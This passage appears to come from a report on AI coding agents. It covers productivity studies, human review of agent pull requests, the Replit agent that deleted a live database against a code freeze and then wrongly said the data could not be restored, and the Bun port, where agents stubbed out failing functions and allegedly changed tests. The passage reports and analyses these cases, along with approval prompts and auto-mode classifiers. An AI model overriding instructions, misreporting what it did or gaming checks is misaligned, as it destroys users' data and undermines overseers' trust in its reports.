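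Unlike the commit row, the release row includes only developers whose projects had a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 3,500 of the 14,000 autocomplete users. They were probably more active than average and so likely to gain less at every stage. But the researchers found a similar decline across the stages at different levels of activity, so the difference in activity probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

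Their measure of releases is also crude. Each week they count the projects a developer has worked on in the past 12 weeks that published at least one release. A version with twice as many new features still counts once, so the measure can miss real gains. It can also rise when no project releases more often, because someone who corrects a line in a busy project gets credit for its releases over the next 12 weeks, even if colleagues did everything else. Users of synchronous agents touched about 26% more projects a week, which could account for much of the 20% rise in releases.

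To check whether people adopt tools when they are already about to work more, the researchers applied their method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, made 14% more commits in the long run, which the researchers treated as no effect. People who started using Docker, which packages programs to run the same way on any machine, made 23% more. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treated 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% for synchronous agents leaves 86%, but subtracting it from the 36% for autocomplete leaves only 13%. GitHub Pro is probably the better comparison for autocomplete, because both analyses used the same year and matching rule, and subtracting its 14% leaves 22%.

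The researchers also say that the 36% gain in commits is consistent with the company trials of Copilot. But those trials found a 26% gain in pull requests, for which this study's estimate is 11%. The two intervals overlap, so the results don't conflict, but they agree less closely than the researchers suggest.

The study covers only public code. In November 2025 its method could identify 24% of the people using Copilot's asynchronous agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use of the agent. It provides little evidence about developers who work only on their employers' private code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, supplied confidential usage and subscription data, and Demirer had earlier worked with GitHub and Microsoft researchers on the web-server trial. The small rise in releases is unflattering to a company that sells coding tools, so it is harder to attribute to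 those ties.

### More new apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, new apps recovered after a long decline, from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no such increase.

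The larger monthly batches of new apps didn't attract more use in their first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the study used ratings for apps on its store. The share of new apps there with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them. The paper goes too far in concluding that the figures rule out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited users. An app that someone builds for their own sports club could be very useful to the members without ever getting ten ratings. But these stores show no sign that the extra apps have found a large new audience.

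### One company's push to double its pull requests

The app-store figures can't show where work gets held up inside a company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on internal records from a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. Its lead author, Hao He, also led the earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of AI coding tools, at first Cursor and later mainly Claude Code.

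The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little after the announcement itself. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they began using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The researchers estimate that adoption and continued use had raised output by about 46% by April 2026, after controlling for whatever affected all developers in a given month.

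The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as the number of pull requests doubled, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the size of AI's contribution is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, and chance could explain the results from the two most cautious methods. Gains were concentrated in codebases started since 2022, where adoption raised output by 44%. In older codebases the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits METR's finding that experienced developers gained nothing from early-2025 tools on mature projects.

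The firm's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because more people were opening them, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The next table applies the reported review shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The shares are rounded, so the categories don't add up exactly.

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
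|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. In the model's terms, each hour of human effort could handle more generated code, mostly because the firm had people read less of it.

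The overall delay also fell because a smaller share of changes went through careful review. The delay peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion. That figure later fell, but for pull requests that received a human comment it was about 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge, so careful review had not become faster.

### Did quality hold up?

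He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality when the reviewers and their standards have changed. Reverts are better evidence, and they made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, even though more changes were merged without human review.

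The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other changes. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have been doing more work overall. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though the data don't record failures that customers noticed.

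Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level by April 2026, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times, after allowing for stable differences between developers. The extra fixes may have been for old bugs that nobody had had time to fix, or for new ones introduced by AI. The researchers couldn't tell which without the firm's issue tracker. They also had no release records, so they can't show whether the increase in pull requests gave customers more or better software.

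This firm had unusually good conditions for a large gain, and the researchers treat its results as an upper limit for the industry. The increase was also expensive, with average spending on Claude Code rising from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026 and the cost per pull request rising more than tenfold.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied a much larger group of firms. A preliminary version of their paper covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for tracking engineering work, AI made coding faster and quality did not seem to suffer, but business results had not caught up. This fits the small rise in releases on GitHub, though business results also depend on many things besides software, such as sales and prices.

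Jellyfish's own figures suggest that changes are merged faster at companies that use AI heavily. Platform Engineering (2026), reporting on a talk about Jellyfish's data, says that full AI adoption, compared with none, is associated with about twice as many merged pull requests per engineer and a 24% shorter median time from first commit to merge. But at the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. A comparison between companies can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between them. The median can also fall when many changes skip human review, even if the reviewed ones wait longer.

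### Who reviews agents' changes in public projects

Public projects show even less human review of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects from the AIDev dataset. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so people probably checked more than 16% of the pull requests.

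Changes from people who don't know a project well normally need the most checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests people made together with AI came from contributors who didn't own any of the code, and that most of the joint pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern in work by people alone. Projects may be giving newcomers with agents easier tasks, but the lack of a review doesn't confirm that a task was easy.

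Some of the apparent neglect of review comes from differences between contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that had them. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A few prolific people whose AI-written work gets little review could produce this result, even if most contributors' AI changes got as much review as their other work.

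When people review generated code, it seems to take more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' changes merged faster on average. The paper suggests they may merge faster because agents get smaller, better-defined tasks. A project can also merge a change quickly because nobody looks at it closely.

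Machine review may not be enough to get a change accepted. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the agent pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Abandonment was also more common in the first group. In about three-fifths of a sample of 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that closed without merging, at most 30% of the review comments were useful. But people may choose to review changes they already want, which would raise the merge rate in the human-reviewed group whatever the quality of the reviews. At the company with the doubling target, an employee usually wanted each change merged, and the merge rate fell only slightly as machines took over much of the reviewing.

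## The Replit agent that deleted a production database

An agent's commands can do harm before anyone reviews its work, as when a malicious package runs during installation. Replit is a company that lets people build and publish software by describing it. In July 2025, its agent deleted a customer's production database, which holds a program's live data, even though the customer had told it to change nothing.

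### Nine days with the agent

Jason Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run online software companies. He was using Replit's agent to build an app for the community and posting about it on X. His aim was "a commercial grade app", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He was delighted at first. He had a prototype within hours, and by 17 July he had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

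Lemkin then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted the whole database during a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". He also says he gave a warning eleven times in capitals, but accounts differ on what it was about. SaaStr connects it with code changes during the freeze, while The Register reports it just after describing a separate error, in which the agent made a database of 4,000 fictional people.

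The freeze was only text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit enforced it. Lemkin resumed work after the deletion and tried another freeze on 20 July. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and he says the agent changed the code again seconds later.

The agent had also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The deleted data was real, but the program was a demo app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

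### Facts and the agent's explanations

Much of the published story comes from messages the agent wrote after the deletion, which Lemkin shared as screenshots. The deletion itself has better support. In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had "deleted data from the production database".

| Claim | Where it comes from | Support |
|---|---|---|
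| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad | Established |
| Development and the live app shared one database | Lemkin and Replit's documentation | Established |
| Lemkin had forbidden changes | Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages | Very likely |
| The database held 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent's message, repeated by SaaStr | Plausible |
| The deletion destroyed "months of work" | The agent's message | Doubtful, since Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days |
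| The agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty | The agent's message, repeated by SaaStr | Unverified |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent's message | False |

When asked why it did something, a language model writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, which may not describe what caused the action. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", and that question already contained most of the confession that followed. The queries may have come back empty, and Replit could presumably check that in its logs. But "panicked" describes a human state and doesn't help find the cause. Masad promised a postmortem to determine "exactly what happened", so Replit apparently didn't yet know. SaaStr's account mentions "destructive commands" but doesn't quote them.

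Lemkin and several news reports also said the agent had lied about the rollback. It may simply have guessed wrong, since Masad said it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack points out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future.

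### One command, three ways to meet it

Suppose a programmer asks for help with an app that shows out-of-date contacts, and the model produces this line of SQL:

```
DELETE FROM executives;
```

It removes every row from the table of executives. The same line carries a very different risk depending on how the tool delivers it.

| | Suggestion in a chat | Request for approval | Action already taken |
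|---|---|---|---|
| State of the data | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deleted |
| What has to happen before it runs | Someone copies it, connects to a database and runs it | Someone presses a key | Nothing |
| Who chose the database | The person running it | Usually the agent or the project's settings | Usually the agent or the project's settings |
| What a careful reader can do | Discard it | Refuse it | Look for a backup |

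A suggested command isn't always safe, because the programmer could run it in the wrong window or put it in a function that the app calls later. But she has to take several steps first, including deciding which database to connect to. When the agent asks for approval to run the command, she only has to press a key. If the agent has already run it, she may learn about it only from its effects.

The line also doesn't name a database, so it looks the same whether it runs on a test copy, where it is harmless, or on the live database, where it is disastrous. In Replit's current system, for example, the test and live environments both use a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. Someone approving the command has to know which database that setting refers to. Lemkin's team didn't know that the preview and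 the live app shared one database, so he could have read a request like this carefully and still approved it, thinking that it affected only test data.

Git can restore an old version of the code from a commit, but commits don't include the rows of a live database. Claude Code's newer "auto mode" reflects this difference. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a separate check, because the user can review those edits later, but it checks shell commands before they run.

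### What ordinary safeguards would have done

Separate test and production databases would have prevented the loss of live data, because the agent could have emptied only the test copy. Testing the finished app would not have helped, because the agent deleted the data while it was still working.

Limited credentials could also have stopped the command. If the password or key that the agent used to connect had allowed it to read and add rows but not delete them, the database would have refused the command. However, an agent building an app usually needs to create and remove tables, so this restriction is hard to work with without a separate test database.

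Replit's stored checkpoints made the deletion reversible, but restoring a database to an earlier moment usually loses whatever people have entered since then. Backups also have to be kept where the agent's credentials can't reach them. The agent falsely told Lemkin it had "destroyed all database versions", but that could happen in a system where the agent has access to the backups.

An approval prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse. He had asked the agent not to change anything, so any request to run a database command should have stood out, even if he was wrong about which database it would affect.

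Replit responded mainly by separating the development and production databases. Masad announced the change within days, along with one-click restoration, better access to documentation for the agent and a mode for planning without changing code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot change the original. The documentation also includes instructions for checking whether an older app still uses one database for both development and production.

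Changes the agent makes to the test database, such as deleting a column, can still reach the live one when the user next publishes the app. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for her approval. It also asks her to confirm when a column has only been renamed, and if she doesn't, Replit drops the column's data. Whether the live data is safe therefore depends partly on how carefully she reads the screen.

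### How often people approve

Claude Code traditionally asked before it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97%.

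A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Someone who reads 1,000 commands and refuses the only dangerous one approves 99.9% of them, only slightly less than someone who approves them all without reading. Researchers have to know which commands were dangerous to tell these two people apart.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

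The testers were working in a practice environment and had no data of their own to lose, so people may well be more careful in real projects. Low stakes don't explain the drop over a session as easily, because the stakes stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. However, danger may be harder to spot in real projects, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous, while the same line of SQL can be routine on one database and destructive on another.

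Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so also having a person confirm every command it allowed would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%.

The classifier does worse on some real mistakes. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In the August post, Anthropic reports more recent improvements but still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

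Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

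Many users had already removed some of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run programs such as Python without asking, which in practice allows nearly any command. These users may never have seen a prompt before a destructive action.

Approving individual commands is therefore a weak form of oversight, at least when an agent asks dozens of times a day. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, though often they may just want something different. A tool could use that attention by asking rarely, when the answer matters, and by naming the database and the number of rows at risk. Separate databases and limited credentials would still be needed, because people sometimes approve too quickly.

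### A vague request and a missing failure rate

In 2026 Anthropic published a case from its internal incident log that had a different cause. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Lemkin's agent acted against a clear instruction, whereas this agent followed one reasonable reading of a vague request. A separate test database would have made no difference. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because a user who has just asked for old branches to be removed could easily approve a command that deletes branches. Anthropic says auto mode would now block the deletion. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger and wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.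 The short published description leaves out whether the team recovered the branches.

OpenAI also disclosed in July 2026 that an internal agent had acted against its instructions. These incidents don't show how often agents do such things, because incident reports leave out comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong. Lemkin was posting daily to an audience, so his case became public almost immediately, while a company that loses data in private may never mention it. Anthropic's 6.3% and 2.4% don't give an overall failure rate either, because they are shares of sessions that a safety system had already flagged.

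People delete databases too, which is one reason companies had backups and separate test systems long before coding agents. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the production database. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same access and count both their mistakes and the commands they run. An agent that is half as likely as a person to make a destructive mistake with each command, but runs five times as many commands, will still make two and a half times as many of those mistakes.

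## The Bun port from Zig to Rust

Lemkin's agent had access to live data, and his freeze was only a written instruction. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, delegated a much larger job to agents, but he checked their work in several ways and kept it out of public releases for months. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. They ported 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 11 days.

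Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that makes both the agent, Claude Code, and the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Claude Code also runs on Bun. Sumner's account is detailed and includes many failures, but it is first-hand, and most outside assessments comment on it without auditing the code.

In Zig, the programmer must release each piece of memory once the program has finished with it. If she forgets, the program uses more and more memory, and if she releases it too early or twice, the program can crash or corrupt its data. JavaScript cleans up memory automatically, and Bun had to combine the two approaches, which repeatedly caused these bugs. Rust normally releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that would release it too early or twice.

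### How 64 agents divided the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Agents then examined every data field in the program to work out when its memory should be released, which the Zig code did not specify, and recorded the answers in a table for later agents. Sumner read both documents. A mistake in either could have spread through the whole port.

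After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the codebase. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or fixed some code, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections.

| Stage | What the agents worked through | What they checked against |
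|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1,448 Zig files | The Zig original, the porting guide and the memory table |
| Compilation | About 16,000 compiler errors | Rust's compiler |
| First runs | Bun's commands, such as `bun test` | Whether the command ran without crashing |
| Local tests | About 100 test files at a time | Bun's existing tests |
| Full tests | Remaining failures on six platforms | The same tests on Linux, macOS and Windows |

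The reviewing agents didn't see the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a C library that would close it a moment later. Rust would have freed the block immediately, so the library would have used it after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled cleanly, but a reviewing agent found the fault. But all the agents ran on Claude, so two reviewers could easily miss the same mistake.

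Several of the workflows went wrong at first. Two minutes into the main translation, agents were running Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work, so Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do what the functions were meant to do, and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

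Instructions weren't enough to control the tests, some of which start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Sumner used the operating system to limit their memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### What Sumner read before merging

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading one line a second without a break would have taken 11.7 days, longer than the port itself took. Sumner instead watched the workflows and read their output for problems. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions, and he read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. When a mistake recurred, he changed the workflow and let the agents redo the code.

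Sumner relied most on Bun's test suite, which on Linux has 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Before merging the port on 14 May, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running on every platform and tried some commands himself.

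He reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics said some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true, since a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. Some changes could also be legitimate. One test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory per level and read the whole file. Someone would have to read the changed tests to settle the matter, which is a much smaller job than reading the port.

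### Faults that passed the tests

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In this simplified example, `insertStale` adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to refresh a page while the programmer edits it:

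```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Both lines check that the function returns the expected value. In Zig, the function runs in every build. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, the ones that users install, so the function never runs there. This broke page refreshing in some React projects, although it still worked in debug builds. Someone comparing the two lines could easily approve them, so a full human reading might not have caught this fault either.

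Someone reading the code would have had a better chance of catching another of the regressions. Bun keeps long file names in a list made up of blocks, and the port reduced the block size from 2,048 to 64. That cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. An agent had marked the new block size as a placeholder in a comment beside it. The reviewing agents evidently let it through, and presumably no test used a project that large.

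Rust's compiler also checked less of this code than it would in a typical Rust program. Programmers can mark a block as `unsafe` to allow operations that the compiler can't verify, such as calls to C libraries. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the team generated with AI a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. By July, about 4% of the Rust code was still in `unsafe` blocks.

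The audit also found functions labelled "safe" that could still misuse memory. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a public bug report about one that could leave the program pointing at memory it had already released. Such a function is worse than one marked unsafe, because the compiler doesn't warn programmers who call it.

### Release and outside assessments

The 11 days cover the work up to the merge. The team released the Rust version 14 weeks later, on 20 August, as *Bun 1.4* (2026). In the meantime, it ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to make it fail. By July, fuzzing had led to around 15 pull requests, which agents wrote and people reviewed.

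Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. Prisma, an outside company, used the Rust version before its official release, for the public beta of Prisma's hosting service. Prisma's engineers had struggled with lost database connections and memory leaks in the old version, and chose the new one after testing it for the same problems.

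Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed by July. For example, a program that bundled the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory with the Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust version. But the 128 fixes include work done after the translation, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 regressions. Later bug counts are also hard to interpret, because *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) lists 202 fixed issues without separating faults in the port from older ones, and at least one of the two regressions fixed in Bun 1.4.2 came from the 1.4.1 update.

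The sharpest criticism comes from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had long objected to the quality of Bun's code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be trusted to check a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust. Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show that the two versions behave alike, so a bug present in both wasn't introduced by the port. But Kelley is right that gaps in the tests can let new bugs through, as happened with the 19 regressions. He also admits he hadn't expected the technology to manage the port at all.

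Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port, though nobody can check this. He says the team would never have spent that time. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks other teams could do the same if they have an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, but many projects have neither.

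### Why a port is easier to delegate than a new product

A port is a good task to delegate to an agent because the old program already defines most of what the new one should do. Suppose a team moves the sign-up form's email check to another language. The new version should accept and reject exactly the same addresses as the old one, even if that means still rejecting those with plus signs. The team can run 10,000 addresses through both versions and compare the results, then decide separately whether to allow plus signs.

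Programmers faced a similar change when compilers began producing machine code for them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) points out that people gradually stopped inspecting each machine instruction and came to rely on test suites, proofs and comparisons between compilers. It also explains that the comparison is limited because a compiler translates a complete program, while an agent often has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests. A port avoids much of the guessing because the agent starts from a complete program.

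The team also keeps more of its knowledge of the code after a port than after most delegated work. Sumner had the agents keep the structure of the Zig code, so people who knew the old version could find their way around the new one. That should limit the loss of comprehension seen in the experiments, though nobody has tested this with Bun's developers.

The makers of a new product often find out what it should do only by using it. Suppose a tennis club asks an agent for an app that lets members book a court for an hour. The agent builds it, and all the tests pass. In the first week, two members book every Saturday morning for the rest of the year. The club realises it needs a limit, and has to decide whether the limit should apply to a person, a family or a time of day. Better tests could not have caught this, because nobody had thought of the rule to test for.

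An agent can still help with a new product, since a rough version is often the quickest way to discover what is missing. The club could try one in an afternoon and throw it away. But if the team keeps the rough version and builds on it, the agent's guesses become part of the product without anyone having chosen them.

### Code that runs but gives a wrong answer

Bun's agents could run their code and fix what failed. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) measures how much this ability helps, using six models and 40 tasks in statistical and econometric analysis. A chatbot only wrote the script, while an agent could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop. The agent succeeded 97% of the time and the chatbot 84%. Another version of the paper, which covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports 97% for the agent and 79% for the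 chatbot.

In the six-model version, agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, and letting the chatbot revise its script achieved most of the gain. The agent removed almost all of the failures in which a script doesn't run or doesn't return every result, but only about half of those in which the script runs and returns a wrong value.

In 100 attempts, the chatbot fails about 16 times and the agent about 3. If all 3 of the agent's failures are silent, and the chatbot has twice as many silent failures, then about 6 of the chatbot's failures are silent and 10 are loud. Of the 90 chatbot scripts that seem to work, 6 are wrong, or about 7%. All 100 of the agent's scripts seem to work, but 3 are wrong. The agent's output is more reliable, but its user gets almost no warning when it fails.

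For example, suppose a survey records a missing income as −9, and a script includes those values in the average. The result is too low but believable. Running the script again produces the same number without an error, so an agent that looks only for error messages won't find the mistake.

A test can expose such a failure by comparing the result with a known answer. Bun's tests contained known answers for many cases, but a researcher usually runs an analysis because she doesn't know the answer. She can run the script on made-up data whose answer she knows, or check that no income is negative. Either check would catch this mistake, if she thinks to do it.

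### Tests and plans instead of reading

Many professionals already control agents without reading every line. Huang and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 for *Professional software developers don't vibe, they control*, and found that developers planned the work and validated what the agents produced. The study is good evidence of how these developers work, but it doesn't measure how many faults they miss. The developers also had the skill to read the code whenever something looked wrong.

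Ferris and Bonilla studied someone who didn't have that option. The operator, as they call her, had no formal training in software engineering but used agents to build a system that a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling and payroll. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

The operator kept control of a few important decisions. She approved or revised the approach to each feature before an agent wrote the feature. A separate agent reviewed the result, and she tried it on a private copy of the system before deciding whether it could go live. Agents also needed her approval to store lessons for later sessions. They did not have permission to access production data.

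This worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a booking. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable, and several of her monitors only checked that backup steps had run. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. If 80 of 100 checks return a result and 76 pass, that method gives 95%, even though only 76 of the 100 are known to have passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

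The operator learned to test her tests by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the right check failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with 84 items from established security guidance that nobody had consulted when writing the checks. Her checks covered 69, which is impressive for someone without training, but she might not have known about the 15 gaps. The study covers one person and has no comparison group, so it can't show that her methods reduced the number of faults.

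Neither study compares these methods with a full reading of the same code. The next table is a judgement about what each method would probably catch, based on faults from this section and the sign-up example.

| Fault | Tests | Approving a plan | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub in place of a working function | Yes, if a test uses the function | No | Yes |
| `debug_assert!` removes a necessary step | Only in a release build | No | Easy to miss |
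| Temporary block size left in the code | Only with a very large project | No | Likely |
| Email check only in the browser | Only if a test sends data straight to the server | Yes, if the plan specifies where the check runs | Yes, if the reader knows how sign-ups reach the server |
| Backup that can't be restored | Only with a trial restoration | Only if the plan includes one | Unlikely |

Tests can replace much of the code reading when someone knows the right answers and the tests cover the cases that matter, as Bun's mostly did. A plan helps with design decisions that the agent would otherwise make alone. Neither tests nor plans help much with dangers nobody has thought of, which include many security flaws. Human readers also miss things, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study showed, and a team that generates code faster than it can review it can't read it all.

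A reviewer can still read a random sample of the functions. If she reads 300 and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the functions contain a fault she would recognise. In a program with 30,000 functions, almost 300 could still be faulty. A sample like this can show that the agents' work is generally poor, but it will probably miss a rare and serious fault. She would do better to read every line of the code that handles passwords, payments or deletion.
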